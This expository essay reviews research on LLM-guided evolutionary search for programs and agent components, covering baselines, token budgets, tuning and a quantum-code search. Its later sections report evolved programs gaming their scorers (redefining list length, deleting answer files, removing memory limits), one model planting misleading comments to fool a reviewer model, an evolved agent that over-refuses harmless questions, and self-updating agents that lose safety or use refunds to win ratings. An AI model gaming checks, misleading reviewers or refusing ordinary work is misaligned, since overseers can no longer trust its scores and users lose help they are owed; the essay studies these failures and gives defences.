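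Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that an evolved rule for assigning jobs to machines, which had been in production for more than a year, recovers an average of 0.7 percent of Google's computing resources worldwide. A new way of splitting up a large matrix multiplication made that step 23 percent faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent. AlphaEvolve also sped up FlashAttention, a common routine in language models, by up to 32.5 percent.

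AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 by 4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's 1969 method needs. On more than 50 open problems in mathematics, it matched the best known solution about 75 percent of the time and improved on it 20 percent of the time.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes more recent results, including a 20 percent cut in the extra data that Google's Spanner database writes to storage. The system also found rules for managing a cache in two days, a task that would otherwise have taken people months. It helped a neural network for planning electricity grids find workable solutions more than 88 percent of the time, up from 14 percent. A logistics company used it to shorten its routes by 10.4 percent.

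These gains are valuable whichever method produced them, and much of the saving was in engineers' time. But the two announcements compare the evolved designs only with earlier designs, not with what the same Gemini models would have found by random sampling or by repeatedly revising one program.

### Simple searches against purpose-built ones

Gideoni, Risi and Gal ran that kind of test in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (February 2026). Their first baseline was random sampling. Their second, sequential sampling, starts the same way and then shows the model earlier programs that ran without errors, chosen at random regardless of score.

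| Task | Budget | Purpose-built system | Random sampling matched or beat it | Sequential sampling matched or beat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine mathematics problems | $20 per problem | ShinkaEvolve | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Ten machine learning competitions | 24 hours each | AIDE | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Ten optimization problems from programming contests | 50 programs each | ShinkaEvolve | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
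| Agent programs for competition mathematics | 50 scored programs, and somewhat more for the purpose-built systems | ShinkaEvolve, ADAS | No clear difference from ShinkaEvolve | Not tested |

In every setting, at least one simple baseline matched or beat the purpose-built system. But on the mathematics problems, the comparison relies on a single ShinkaEvolve run per problem, because running all three methods cost more than $70 each time. It also used ShinkaEvolve in place of AlphaEvolve, whose code isn't public. AlphaEvolve, which probably had a much larger budget, still had better published results on several problems. On one, which asks how many spheres can touch a central sphere in 11 dimensions, it reached 593, while both baselines reached 438.

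How a person set up the problem often mattered more than the search. In one problem, where the goal was to find the lowest possible bound on a mathematical quantity, every method, including AlphaEvolve, lowered the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem so that the programs could search a wider class of functions, and every method they tested reached 0.3482, a further improvement about 20 times as large as the first.

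Hints in the prompt also affected the results. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for packing circles into a square contains expert advice. The system found its best known result in all three runs with that prompt, but in only one of three with a plain prompt. A system with a better prompt can therefore appear to have a better search method.

The agent programs are closest to the subagents that a developer might want to breed. On a later year's competition, the programs from every search did worse than a hand-written majority vote over five or ten answers. Much of this shortfall came from selection bias, because each candidate's score was based on only about 100 answers. When Gideoni and colleagues retested the most promising programs more thoroughly before choosing one, random sampling found a program about as good as the ten-answer vote, which takes two lines of code.

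### Revising a single program

Google DeepMind's later work partly supported the February study. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) used an evolutionary algorithm to coordinate subagents that write computer-checked proofs. The system solved 9 of 353 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, including two that had been open for 56 years. Each solution cost a few hundred dollars, not counting the failed attempts on the other 344 problems. According to Gideoni and colleagues, the same work found a very simple pipeline competitive with AlphaEvolve at this kind of task, even with budgets of hundreds of dollars.

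In September, Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026) replied more critically in *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, pointing out that the February baselines didn't consistently beat both AlphaEvolve and ShinkaEvolve in any domain. Their own method has no archive or crossover, but it does use selection. In each round, a language model writes 64 or 512 modified versions of the best program so far, and the best version replaces it if it scores at least as well.

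With an open model of 20 billion weights, this method packed 26 circles into a square with radii adding up to 2.635983, compared with AlphaEvolve's 2.635863. The search took 14 rounds of 512 programs and less than five hours on eight graphics processors. After 70 rounds, the method also slightly improved on AlphaEvolve's result for a problem about overlapping functions. On a problem about sums and differences of sets, it reached 1.110, below AlphaEvolve's 1.158, and random sampling did just as well.

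Beck and colleagues also tried evolving the language model's weights during the search. An evolution strategy raised the average score of the programs but lowered the best score, which is the only score that matters when the aim is to find one good program. Adding random noise to the weights without learning from it worked better, and sampling from the unchanged model worked better still.

Repeated revision is a form of evolution with a population of one, so the results support keeping the best design and varying it. They cast doubt on the extra mechanisms that many systems add, at least for problems where a program's score is exact. When scores are noisy, a program that scored well by luck could be kept as the best for a long time, and a population gives some protection against that.

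### Counting tokens instead of candidates

Comparing methods at equal budgets requires a common unit, and most papers use the number of candidates. But a request to improve a program includes that program and often several others, so it uses far more tokens than a request to write one from scratch.

*LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference in 600 logged runs across three evolutionary systems and five tasks. An evolved candidate used between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens, and an independent sample between 4,000 and 6,000. The tokens used in an evolutionary search with 200 candidates could therefore produce more than 1,000 independent samples. The table shows the range of evolution's lead across the three systems, excluding programs that exploited faults in the scoring.

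| Task | Tokens per evolved candidate, relative to a sample | Lead with equal candidates | Lead with equal tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing points in a triangle (Heilbronn problem) | 6.0 | 31 to 33% | 23 to 28% |
| Planning data transfers between clouds | 5.8 | 2 to 6% | −1 to 5% |
| Packing circles | 4.6 | 2 to 4% | 1 to 4% |
| Scheduling database transactions | 7.2 | 3 to 4% | 2 to 4% |
| Scheduling a language model server | 4.8 | 0% | 0% |

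Changing the unit lowered the average lead only from 9 to 7 percent. For most tasks, the lead was small in either unit, and about three quarters of the average lead came from one task, the Heilbronn problem. Oved and colleagues suggest that editing a good solution to that problem keeps producing improvements for a long time, while on the other tasks a fresh attempt works almost as well as editing.

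The comparison also stops early, between 28 and 48 million tokens, because the researchers ran out of random samples. By then, doubling the number of samples improved the best score by less than 4 percent on every task, while the evolutionary searches were still improving, so evolution's lead might grow with a larger token budget.

*Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) found a clearer benefit. It evolved small programs that divide a mobile network's capacity among different services, with 64 candidates per run and ten runs per method. Random sampling gained little after the first few programs, while evolution kept improving. Each method had the same number of candidates, but tokens were not matched, so evolution may have used more of them. Even so, more samples would probably have closed only part of the gap, because sampling had nearly stopped improving.

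The safest way to compare search budgets is by the total cost of writing, testing and retrying candidates. Counting only the tokens spent on writing them misses most of the cost when testing is the main expense. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that scoring one agent program typically costs $1 to $10, far more than writing one. In that case, methods that score the same number of candidates have nearly equal budgets.

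A single run per method isn't enough either. An earlier study, *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026), ran each of the three systems 40 times per task. On the data transfer task, EvoX ranked last on typical single runs and first on the best of 40. The best way to divide a budget also varied. With a tenth of the full budget on the server task, EvoX did best with 4 runs of 196 candidates each, and OpenEvolve with 36 runs of 22. A developer who compares one long run of each system could easily choose the wrong one, and the February study's single ShinkaEvolve runs have the same weakness.

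### How much of the gain is tuning?

Even when evolution really does beat random sampling, the lead can come from something simpler than new ideas, such as adjusting numbers. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) classified every edit in 121 runs of four evolutionary systems on mathematics and programming-contest problems, with 100 rounds per run. Most often, an edit adjusted a number, but edits that changed a program's overall design or made it more efficient were more likely to raise its score.

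To see what the adjustments contributed, the researchers took 36 programs from the middle of runs on mathematics problems. A language model picked the numbers worth tuning in each program, typically six. Bayesian optimization then tried 24 settings of these numbers, the first eight at random, without changing the rest of the program. This improved 22 of the 36 programs.

For 15 programs, they also compared the tuned score with the best score the full run reached. Tuning matched or beat that score in 13 cases. In the most extreme case, the evolutionary run finished at 0.521, and tuning a program from partway through that run gave 0.886.

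Evolution had still written the programs that Bayesian optimization tuned, so this doesn't show that tuning could replace the whole search. It suggests using a language model to look for new structures and a method that needs less compute to set the numbers. There were only fifteen comparisons, all from mathematics, where a small change in a number can matter a great deal. Tuning might help much less with an agent program whose main weakness is a misleading prompt.

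The search also restored code it had already deleted. In a typical run, about 30 percent of the lines it added were identical to lines it had deleted from the same lineage, usually about five rounds earlier. The share rose over time in 118 of the 121 runs. Some of this is harmless, since undoing a bad edit restores old lines. But the language model often had no record of what earlier versions had tried, and Pelleriti and colleagues suggest showing it the parent's deletion history.

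Most of the budget went to programs that played no part in the final result. On the mathematics problems, the winning program was typically only six edits away from the starting one. The other 94 rounds weren't useless, because nobody could have known in advance which six edits would work. But since so few edits reached the winning program, a developer should judge a search by what it found rather than by how many generations it ran.

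### A search for quantum codes

The choice of score can reverse a comparison between search methods. A search for quantum error-correcting codes, published in June 2026, shows how.

Such a code protects k qubits, the units of quantum information, by spreading them over n physical qubits. Its distance, d, is the smallest number of physical qubits that errors must affect to change the protected information without being detected. A code with a distance of 2 can detect one error but can't correct it. Researchers often rank codes by a figure of merit, kd²/n. A well-known code with n = 144, k = 12 and d = 12 has a merit of 12.

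In *Evolutionary Discovery of Bivariate Bicycle Codes with LLM-Guided Search*, Cruz-Benito, Cross and colleagues (2026) had language models rewrite programs that generate codes of several sizes. To compare this with simpler methods, they needed a measure that a computer could calculate exactly, so they took the highest k each method found at each of eight settings of the code's layout and added up the eight values.

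| Method | Codes evaluated | Sum of highest k |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm that edits the same kind of program | 14,000 | 1,037 |
| Language-model search, first campaign | 213,216 | 704 |
| Language-model search, third campaign | 49,699 | 704 |
| Genetic algorithm that edits the codes directly | 80,000 | 703 |
| Random codes | 80,000 | 299 |
| Starting program, unchanged | 21,962 | 276 |

By this measure, a plain genetic algorithm won easily. Its total was within 4 percent of the maximum of 1,080, which would require k to be half of n in all eight settings. But every code it settled on had a distance of 2 or less. A code with n = 144, k = 72 and d = 2 adds 72 to the sum but has a merit of only 2. The language-model search's best new code of the standard type with six-qubit checks (n = 288, k = 16, d = 12) has a merit of 8, though it adds only 16 to the sum.

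The genetic algorithm received no information about distance, so nothing steered it away from useless codes. The language models' prompts included some knowledge of the field, and their score included an estimate of distance. The two methods also had very different budgets. Cruz-Benito and colleagues therefore warn against taking the result as proof that language models search better. A fair test would give both methods the same correct distances.

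The language-model search didn't have correct distances either. In its first three campaigns, it used a standard method that randomly searches for small patterns of damaging errors and reports the smallest one it finds. When the method misses the smallest pattern, the distance comes out too high. For one code with n = 360 and k = 40, the estimate was 24 and the true distance was 2. Because the merit depends on the square of the distance, this 12-fold error raised the merit 144-fold, from 0.44 to 64.

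Selection then favored codes with a high k, for which the estimate was most wrong. Of the 154 codes from the first three campaigns, 87 belonged to one family, all with a true distance of 2 or 4. Many of the 87 were the same code in a different form, so only 12 were distinct. An exact calculation exposed the problem in less than a second for codes with a distance of 2.

The researchers added exact calculations to the search for the last two campaigns. The five campaigns together took about 140 hours, cost about $400 and produced 465 distinct codes. One of the later codes, with larger checks, reached a merit of 11.1, but no code of the standard type beat the best earlier merit for its size. The search was cheap enough to be worthwhile as a survey of possible codes, although it set no record for overall quality.

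### When evolution repays its cost

Evolution is most likely to be worth using when good designs lie many steps beyond the model's first attempts and the score rises along the way, as in the Heilbronn problem. A developer can check for this by spending the first tenth or so of the budget on random samples, which can also serve as the first population. If the best score is still rising quickly, drawing more samples is the better choice. If it has leveled off, the next step is to revise the best design repeatedly, in several separate runs. A larger population with crossover becomes worth trying when those runs get stuck at designs with different strengths. The design's numerical parameters can be tuned once its structure has settled.

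The score also has to be reliable enough to guide selection over many generations. An exact check may be too slow to run on every candidate, but the developer can run it on the highest-scoring ones every few generations. If an error in the score is found only at the end, it will already have affected every earlier generation.

Finally, the component must be used enough to recover the cost of the search. The memory program that Ding and colleagues evolved for accuracy and cost saves $3.43 per 1,000 questions compared with SimpleMem. If the search had cost $2,000, it would pay for itself after about 580,000 questions. But suppose a $500 search by repeated revision had found an equally accurate program costing $2.50 per 1,000 questions, 47 cents more than the evolved one. The extra $1,500 for evolution would then take about 3.2 million questions to recover. A company with a busy assistant might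 reach that number in weeks, while a small team might never reach it.

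## How evolved components raise the score without doing the task

An evolved component is worth the search only if it does the task the score is meant to measure. Selection depends only on the score, so a candidate that scores well through a flaw in the test leaves as many offspring as one that scores well by doing the task, and often more.

Such candidates may be rare, but a search makes many candidates. Suppose one child in 1,000 exploits a flaw. A developer who tries 20 designs by hand has a 2 percent chance of producing at least one that does, while a search that makes 2,000 children has an 86 percent chance. If the exploit gives a perfect score, no candidate without it can score higher. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that the descendants of one program that exploits a flaw can spread through the population and make the rest of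 the search almost meaningless.

An exploit is also often simpler than a real solution, so the search may reach it first. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of stories from researchers, includes a case from 1994. Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures and scored them on their average speed over ten simulated seconds, hoping they would learn to walk. Instead, they became tall and rigid and got their speed by falling over. Sims solved the problem by letting each creature settle before the measurement began.

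These failures are of three kinds, which call for different remedies.

| Failure | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting the scorer | A sudden jump in the score, or a high score for output that looks wrong | Reject invalid output before scoring, and check the winners with a separate measure |
| Fitting the test items | The search score rises while the score on unseen tasks stalls or falls | Vary the tasks, and choose the winner on unseen ones |
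| Losing a property nobody scored | Nothing in the score, but a drop on a separate test compared with the starting design | Test the property during the search and require a minimum |

### Exploiting the scorer

Two early examples come from GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty programs. Researchers gave it a sorting program that sometimes failed, along with tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program always return an empty list, which passed because an empty list counts as sorted. In another experiment, the scorer compared each program's output with correct answers stored in files. One candidate deleted the files, and the scorer then gave every candidate a perfect score.

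Exploits can be more elaborate when a language model writes the mutations. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) followed 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 experiments with AlphaEvolve over three months. AlphaEvolve can't edit the scoring program, but one evolved program created a new type of list and changed what "length" meant for it. When a scorer checks the length of such a list, it gets whatever value the evolved code returns. Converting each answer to plain numbers or text before scoring would prevent that exploit.

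Before each experiment started, an agent also checked it for known loopholes. The agent caught many common ones, but exploits still appeared often during the runs, so the mathematicians tended to start with a short run, look at its output, fix the scoring and start again.

A strict check on the output can be very simple. In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) evolved programs that decide which parts of a long text a language model should keep in its working memory. One mutation deleted the few characters of code that limited how much a program could keep. The program then kept everything and got an artificially high score, because the model could answer questions with the full text in memory. The researchers tightened the rules on how many items a program may return and on whether those items are valid and free of duplicates.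 A program that breaks these rules now counts as invalid and gets no quality score.

Limiting what a mutation can change also helps. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025) reports that exploits were more frequent and subtler when the language model making the mutations could rewrite a whole file than when it could make only small edits. Allowing only small edits also makes some good designs harder to reach. In one exploit from the paper, an evolved program was supposed to spread work evenly among a language model's "experts", which are sub-networks that each handle part of the input. The program balanced the work well by giving zero weight to 97 percent of the experts.

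Another defense is to have a second agent read each successful program. In *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, this agent judges whether the program solves the problem or exploits the scorer. The search bars flagged programs from becoming parents, so a flagged exploit doesn't spread even if it received a high score.

A reviewer can also be misled. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for varied programming puzzles in which one language model wrote the puzzles and another labeled the skills each required. The search used these labels to fill an archive with a puzzle for every combination of skills. The first model began to add comments claiming that simple, unrelated code required advanced skills, and the second model copied the claims into its labels, so the archive seemed to fill with varied puzzles. The remedy was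 to show the labeling model only the code.

When the scorer is itself a trained network, its predictions are also unreliable for inputs unlike its training data. In another case from the same collection, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber used CMA-ES to evolve a controller inside a neural network's imitation of the video game Doom. The controller evolved to move in ways that stopped the imitation monsters from shooting, which would not have worked in the real game. Selection favored controllers that reached situations the network predicted badly, much as it favored quantum codes whose distances a faulty estimate had inflated.

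Dharna and colleagues also describe how Jon Bird and Paul Layzell tried to evolve an electronic circuit that would produce a steady signal of its own. One circuit got a nearly perfect score, but a separate measurement with an oscilloscope showed that its signal fluctuated rapidly. The circuit had become a radio receiver and was amplifying signals from nearby computers. These signals looked steady during the two milliseconds that the scorer measured. Measuring for longer, or moving the circuit to another room, would probably have revealed this during the search.

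### Fitting the test items

A scorer can work as intended and still reward a component that exploits a pattern in the test instead of learning the task. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes small evolved networks that had to learn during their lifetimes which objects were food and which were poison. Some of the best networks ignored most of what they could sense. Food and poison always alternated, so a network could succeed by treating each object as the opposite of the last one. Randomizing the order solved the problem.

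Unlike selection bias, fitting changes the candidate itself, for example by adding an instruction that helps with one test question but makes the component worse elsewhere.

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026), researchers evolved agent programs on 45 Terminal-Bench tasks, chose the best program using 10 others, and tested it on another 34. On those 34 tasks, the evolved program scored 1.2 points higher than the original with Claude Opus 4.6, the same with GPT-5.4, and 1.4 points lower with GPT-5.4 mini.

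These results suggest that the programs learned little that generalizes, but the tests used few tasks. For an agent that passes half its tasks, the score from a single run on 10 tasks has a standard error of about 16 percentage points, so the step meant to prevent overfitting was close to a random choice. On 34 tasks the standard error is about 9 points, so the final test could have missed a real gain of several points.

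By contrast, *HarnessBank* (2026) found that gains largely carried over to unseen tasks. It evolved agent programs for Qwen3.6-27B on six benchmarks and scored each winning program once on unseen tasks. All six gains were statistically significant. Two were larger than the gains on the training tasks, three kept 86 to 92 percent of the training gain, and one kept 65 percent. The benchmark with the largest training gain lost the largest share of it, as one would expect if luck or overfitting had inflated that gain most.

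The two studies may disagree because their tasks differ. A format fix like GRAFT's also works on unseen tasks, while a trick for one command-line problem may be useless for the next. The strength of the model doesn't seem to explain the disagreement, since the Terminal-Bench researchers thought weaker models were especially prone to fitting, yet the gains in *HarnessBank* came from a fairly small model.

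A program can also improve on unseen tasks at first and then get worse. *EMHO* (2026) evolved programs for agents that navigate and handle objects. The evolved programs did better than the original on unseen tasks, but in several runs later versions kept or raised their search score while their score on unseen tasks leveled off or fell. Since the last version or the one with the highest search score is not always the best one to use, a developer can save versions along the way and choose among them with a separate validation set.

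Varying the training tasks makes it harder for the search to overfit to them. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) draws every batch of training tasks from five benchmarks in different fields, so an edit has to work for all of them. The researchers measure progress only on separate tasks, and also test on five benchmarks that the first stage of the search never used.

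### AgentBreeder and the program that refused

In *AgentBreeder*, Rosser and Foerster (2025) added safety to the score and found that a program could raise its safety score by refusing to answer.

Their system's defensive mode evolves agent programs for both ability and safety.

1. The search starts with seven hand-designed programs, such as a debate between agents.
2. In each generation, Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes ten new programs by mutation or crossover.
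3. Each new program takes an ability test and a safety test. In the safety test, it responds to 100 prompts that try to draw out harmful answers, and a language model judges the responses against a set of principles.
4. The search groups programs with similar code and picks parents from each group's Pareto front for ability and safety.

Rosser and Foerster made three runs, each with a different ability benchmark: reading comprehension, general knowledge and graduate-level science. Each run lasted 20 generations and produced 200 new programs. The researchers then tested the chosen programs on 250 new questions per benchmark.

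The chosen programs scored 79.4 percent higher on safety, on average, than the safest starting design, which scored 40.8. Results varied widely between runs, with the chosen programs scoring 86.0, 84.4 and 49.2. Rosser and Foerster also report that ability stayed level or improved, but in the reading run the chosen program scored 62.0 on reading, compared with 78.0 for the best starting design.

The low safety score of 49.2 came from the science run. The table shows why Rosser and Foerster didn't choose a safer program.

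| Program | Science | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safest starting design | 30.8 | 40.8 | 85.2 |
| Evolved, highest science score | 39.2 | 52.0 | 57.6 |
| Evolved, highest safety score | 31.2 | 95.2 | 49.6 |
| Evolved, final choice | 36.8 | 49.2 | 86.8 |

The program with 95.2 on safety got that score by refusing questions. Its helpfulness was measured on TruthfulQA, a set of ordinary questions about subjects such as health and law, and it scored only 49.6. All seven starting designs scored between 85 and 88.

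The ability test didn't prevent this because it contained only science questions, which the program still answered about as well as the starting designs did. The safety test contained only harmful requests, for which refusal is a good response. Neither test included harmless questions on other subjects, so a program could refuse those without losing a point. One safety change the search could suggest was a fail-safe that returns a default answer when it detects something harmful. An overly sensitive fail-safe would produce this kind of behavior, although Rosser and Foerster don't trace the program's origin.

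Measuring helpfulness exposed the problem, but adding it to the total would not have solved it, because the refusing program's three scores add up to 176.0 and those of the final choice to 172.8. The refusing program would also have stayed on a Pareto front, because no other program was as safe. Rosser and Foerster explicitly excluded programs that exploited the safety test. A minimum score for helpfulness, such as 80, would also have excluded the refusing program, however high its safety score.

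The program finally chosen in the science run was helpful, but most of the safety gain was gone. Its 8.4-point lead over the safest starting design falls just short of statistical significance. One reason for the loss may be that helpfulness played no part in choosing parents. For 20 generations, selection did not specifically favor programs that were both safe and helpful, and the final program had to come from those the search had produced.

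The program chosen in the reading run scored high on both safety (86.0) and helpfulness (83.6), but this was the program that did worse at reading. Another program from that run scored 79.0 on reading but only 46.4 on safety. Adding an objective therefore blocks one shortcut, but if the final program is chosen by a sum of scores, a large gain on one objective can still outweigh a serious loss on another.

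AgentBreeder also has an adversarial mode, whose results suggest that a program can stay competent at ordinary tasks while becoming less safe.

### Safety lost while optimizing for ability

Most searches don't score safety. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested how safety changes when a search improves a workflow for writing code. They used AFlow, which explores a tree of possible workflows and doesn't keep a population in the usual sense. The search started with a single call to Qwen2.5-72B and ran for 20 rounds on ordinary programming problems. They then gave the original workflow and the best evolved one a set of requests for harmful code.

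The refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3 percent with the original workflow to 5.6 percent with the evolved one, and the share that led to harmful code rose from 54.4 to 83.1 percent. Nothing in the evolved workflow looked dangerous. It made three separate attempts at each problem and then had the model combine them or choose among them, a common way to improve accuracy.

A short calculation suggests how this could remove refusals. If each attempt has a 36.3 percent chance of being a refusal, and the last step prefers any attempt that contains code, the workflow refuses only when all three attempts do:

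0.363³ ≈ 0.048

That is 4.8 percent, close to the measured 5.6. The calculation assumes the three attempts are unrelated, but they probably aren't, since all three respond to the same request, so the close match may be partly luck. Shao and colleagues also point to this step, which they found favored more detailed answers that were sometimes the more harmful ones.

Adding a safety instruction to that step helped only a little. Refusals rose to 13.1 percent, and the share of requests that led to harmful code fell to 77.5 percent. The experiment covers one model and one evolved workflow, so it shows that searching for ability can reduce safety but not how often this happens.

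Rosser and Foerster provide some evidence that selecting only for ability doesn't always reduce safety. They also ran AgentBreeder with ability as its only objective. Compared with a starting design for each benchmark, safety rose from 31.2 to 39.4 in the reading run and from 17.8 to 58.0 in the general knowledge run, but fell from 55.6 to 43.8 in the science run. When safety isn't scored, it can apparently rise or fall, depending on which structure the search selects.

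Agents that revise their own instructions can become less safe in a similar way, even without a population. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent record strategies from its earlier work. When it used them as a memory, its refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 99.4 to 54.4 percent. In a simulated customer service job, another agent stayed safe for dozens of rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It began to use refunds to get good ratings, and its rate of unsafe decisions rose abruptly.

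The benchmark *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) examined such changes in more detail. It gave agents a fictional person's email, calendar, finances and other records. The agents did a series of everyday tasks and could update their instructions, memory handling or tools. The researchers then stopped the updates and compared each agent on new tasks with a copy that had never updated itself.

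The updated agents completed 47.2 percent of the new tasks, and the unchanged copies 35.7 percent. The updated agents also failed on safety in 316 of 720 tests and the copies in none, but this contrast exaggerates the effect because the researchers had searched for tasks on which the updated agent failed and its copy didn't. Across all the versions of the tasks they tried, the updated agents failed in 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32 percent) and the copies in 833 (24 percent). Even this comparison may favor the copies somewhat, since the search kept revising tasks to bring out failures in the updated agents.

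Many of the harmful updates were useful where the agent first made them. One agent wrote a tool that removed private details only when asked. Updates to tools led to failures in 56 percent of the 240 tests that covered them, compared with 39 percent for instructions and 37 percent for memory. An error in a tool may be especially harmful because it recurs in every later task that uses the tool.

*Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) describes a similar case. An agent saved a procedure from a malicious task and later used it in a harmless one, packaging software. The procedure helped complete the packaging task, but it also recorded details of the agent's environment, which nobody had requested. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, concludes that success on one task does not justify reusing an update more widely, because the conditions that made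 it safe may no longer hold.

Evolution can degrade properties other than safety. In *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026), workflows that evolved on complex tasks became longer and got worse at simple tasks they had previously done well. This resembles the forgetting caused by evolution strategies, although evolving the workflows never changed the model's weights.

The developer can first list the things the job requires that the original component already does well, such as answering harmless questions, refusing harmful requests and protecting private data. Each item needs its own short test, which the search runs on promising candidates every few generations. A candidate that falls below the minimum on any test can't become a parent. A large loss is easy to detect with 30 questions. A component as helpful as the starting designs would get about 26 right, while one like AgentBreeder's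 refusing program would get about 15. Detecting a fall from 86 to 80 percent would take several hundred questions.

Once such a test determines which candidates survive, it becomes part of the score, and selection can also favor candidates that exploit its loopholes. The winner therefore needs a final check with different kinds of questions, including harmless ones that look risky and harmful ones from outside the component's usual subject.

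## Checking what an evolved component has learned

Suppose a developer evolves a small network to return the absolute value of a number, and it answers correctly on every test input between −1 and 1. The network may compute |x|, or it may compute an endless zigzag wave that matches |x| only over that range. For an input of 1.5, |x| is 1.5 but the wave's value is 0.5. Lehman and Stanley use these two functions in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) to show that several equally tidy rules can fit the same data.

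A developer has to find out whether an evolved component passes its tests, what rule it uses to pass them, and what it will do with inputs unlike the tests. A pass alone reveals little about the rule, and a developer who doesn't know the rule can only guess about other inputs.

### What a clean test record proves

If a component fails on a share p of all inputs, it passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on p is the failure rate at which a clean record would occur only 5 percent of the time:

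(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, and the logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so

p ≈ 3/n

With 300 tests and no failures, the bound is about 1 percent, and with 3,000 it is about 0.1 percent. One failure in 3,000 tests raises the bound to 0.16 percent, and two raise it to 0.21 percent. A component that passes all 3,000 tests could still fail 1,000 times a day if it handles a million requests a day.

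The tests have to be independent. Suppose a developer makes 3,000 tests by rewording 100 questions 30 times each. If the component tends to get all versions of a question right or all of them wrong, the results provide little more evidence than 100 tests would, and the bound is closer to 3 percent.

The bound also applies only to inputs like those tested. Suppose a component always fails when a request contains a certain phrase, which appears in one of every 100,000 requests. A test of 3,000 random requests has a 3 percent chance of including the phrase, but an attacker who knows the phrase can put it in every request.

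The formula is invalid if the same tests guided the search. Suppose a search produces 1,000 candidates that each fail on 2 percent of inputs, and runs each one on its own 300 tests. Any one candidate has a 0.98³⁰⁰, or 0.23 percent, chance of passing all 300, but there is a 90 percent chance that at least one of the 1,000 does. The search picks that candidate, and the formula puts its failure rate below 1 percent when the true rate is 2 percent. The bound is therefore wrong 90 percent of the time, although it should be wrong at most 5 percent of the time.

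If the developer had chosen all 1,000 candidates before testing any of them, replacing 0.05 with 0.05/1,000 would correct the bound, raising it from 1 to 3.3 percent. But an evolutionary search builds later candidates from the results of earlier ones, so this correction isn't safe either. Fresh tests avoid the problem if the developer uses them only once. If the component fails one and the developer repairs it, the repaired version needs new tests.

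### The circuit that used unconnected parts

A much-cited experiment from 1996 shows that an evolved component can follow a rule very different from anything its designer expected. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes evolving a circuit on an FPGA, a chip whose cells and connections software can rearrange. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by outputting a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other.

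Telling the two tones apart is easy with a clock to time the input, but Thompson gave the circuit no clock and no parts outside the chip. The circuit could use only a 10 by 10 corner of the chip's 64 by 64 cells, and many people thought it couldn't do the task. Each cell responds within a few nanoseconds, while one cycle of the tones lasts 0.1 or 1 millisecond, tens of thousands of times longer.

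Each of the 50 candidates was a string of 1,800 bits that set what the 100 cells did and how they connected. Thompson's program loaded each candidate onto the real chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and scored the difference in average output voltage between the tones. The best candidate passed unchanged into the next generation, and crossover and mutation produced the other 49. The best circuit in the first generation gave 5 volts whatever the input. By generation 220, the best one was mostly copying its input to its output. The last visible errors disappeared at about generation 4,100, and Thompson studied the best circuit from generation 5,000. The whole run took two to three weeks.

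To find out which cells mattered, Thompson first traced every path that led to the output, which ruled out about half of the circuit. A program then fixed cells at constant values, one after another, and kept each change if the score didn't fall. This left only 32 cells that mattered.

Some of those 32 cells had no path to the output, so they would have looked useless on a wiring diagram. But holding one of them at a constant value severely damaged the circuit's performance, even though no other cell used that value as an input. Thompson suggested that these cells affected their neighbors through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

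Thompson also tested the circuit under conditions that had not counted toward its score. It gave a steady 5 volts for all tested frequencies above 4.5 kHz and a steady 0 volts below 1.6 kHz, so it had learned more than two particular tones. It was less tolerant of temperature changes. During evolution, the chip had stayed within 5 degrees of 31.2°C, and the circuit worked perfectly over that range. When Thompson warmed the chip to 43.0°C with a light bulb, or cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows, the output began to flicker for one of the tones.

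The circuit depended on its exact location too. It lost about 7 percent of its fitness when moved to another part of the same chip. Another member of the final population came within 0.1 percent of a perfect score in the new location, and 100 more generations of evolution restored perfect performance. In later tests, the circuit also performed worse on a second chip of the same model.

Such differences between chips still exist. In *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021) loaded one hand-made oscillator onto four FPGAs of a newer model. It ran at 9.365, 9.503, 9.538 and 9.912 MHz, a spread of nearly 6 percent. A search that scores candidates on one chip can produce a solution that depends on that chip's speed.

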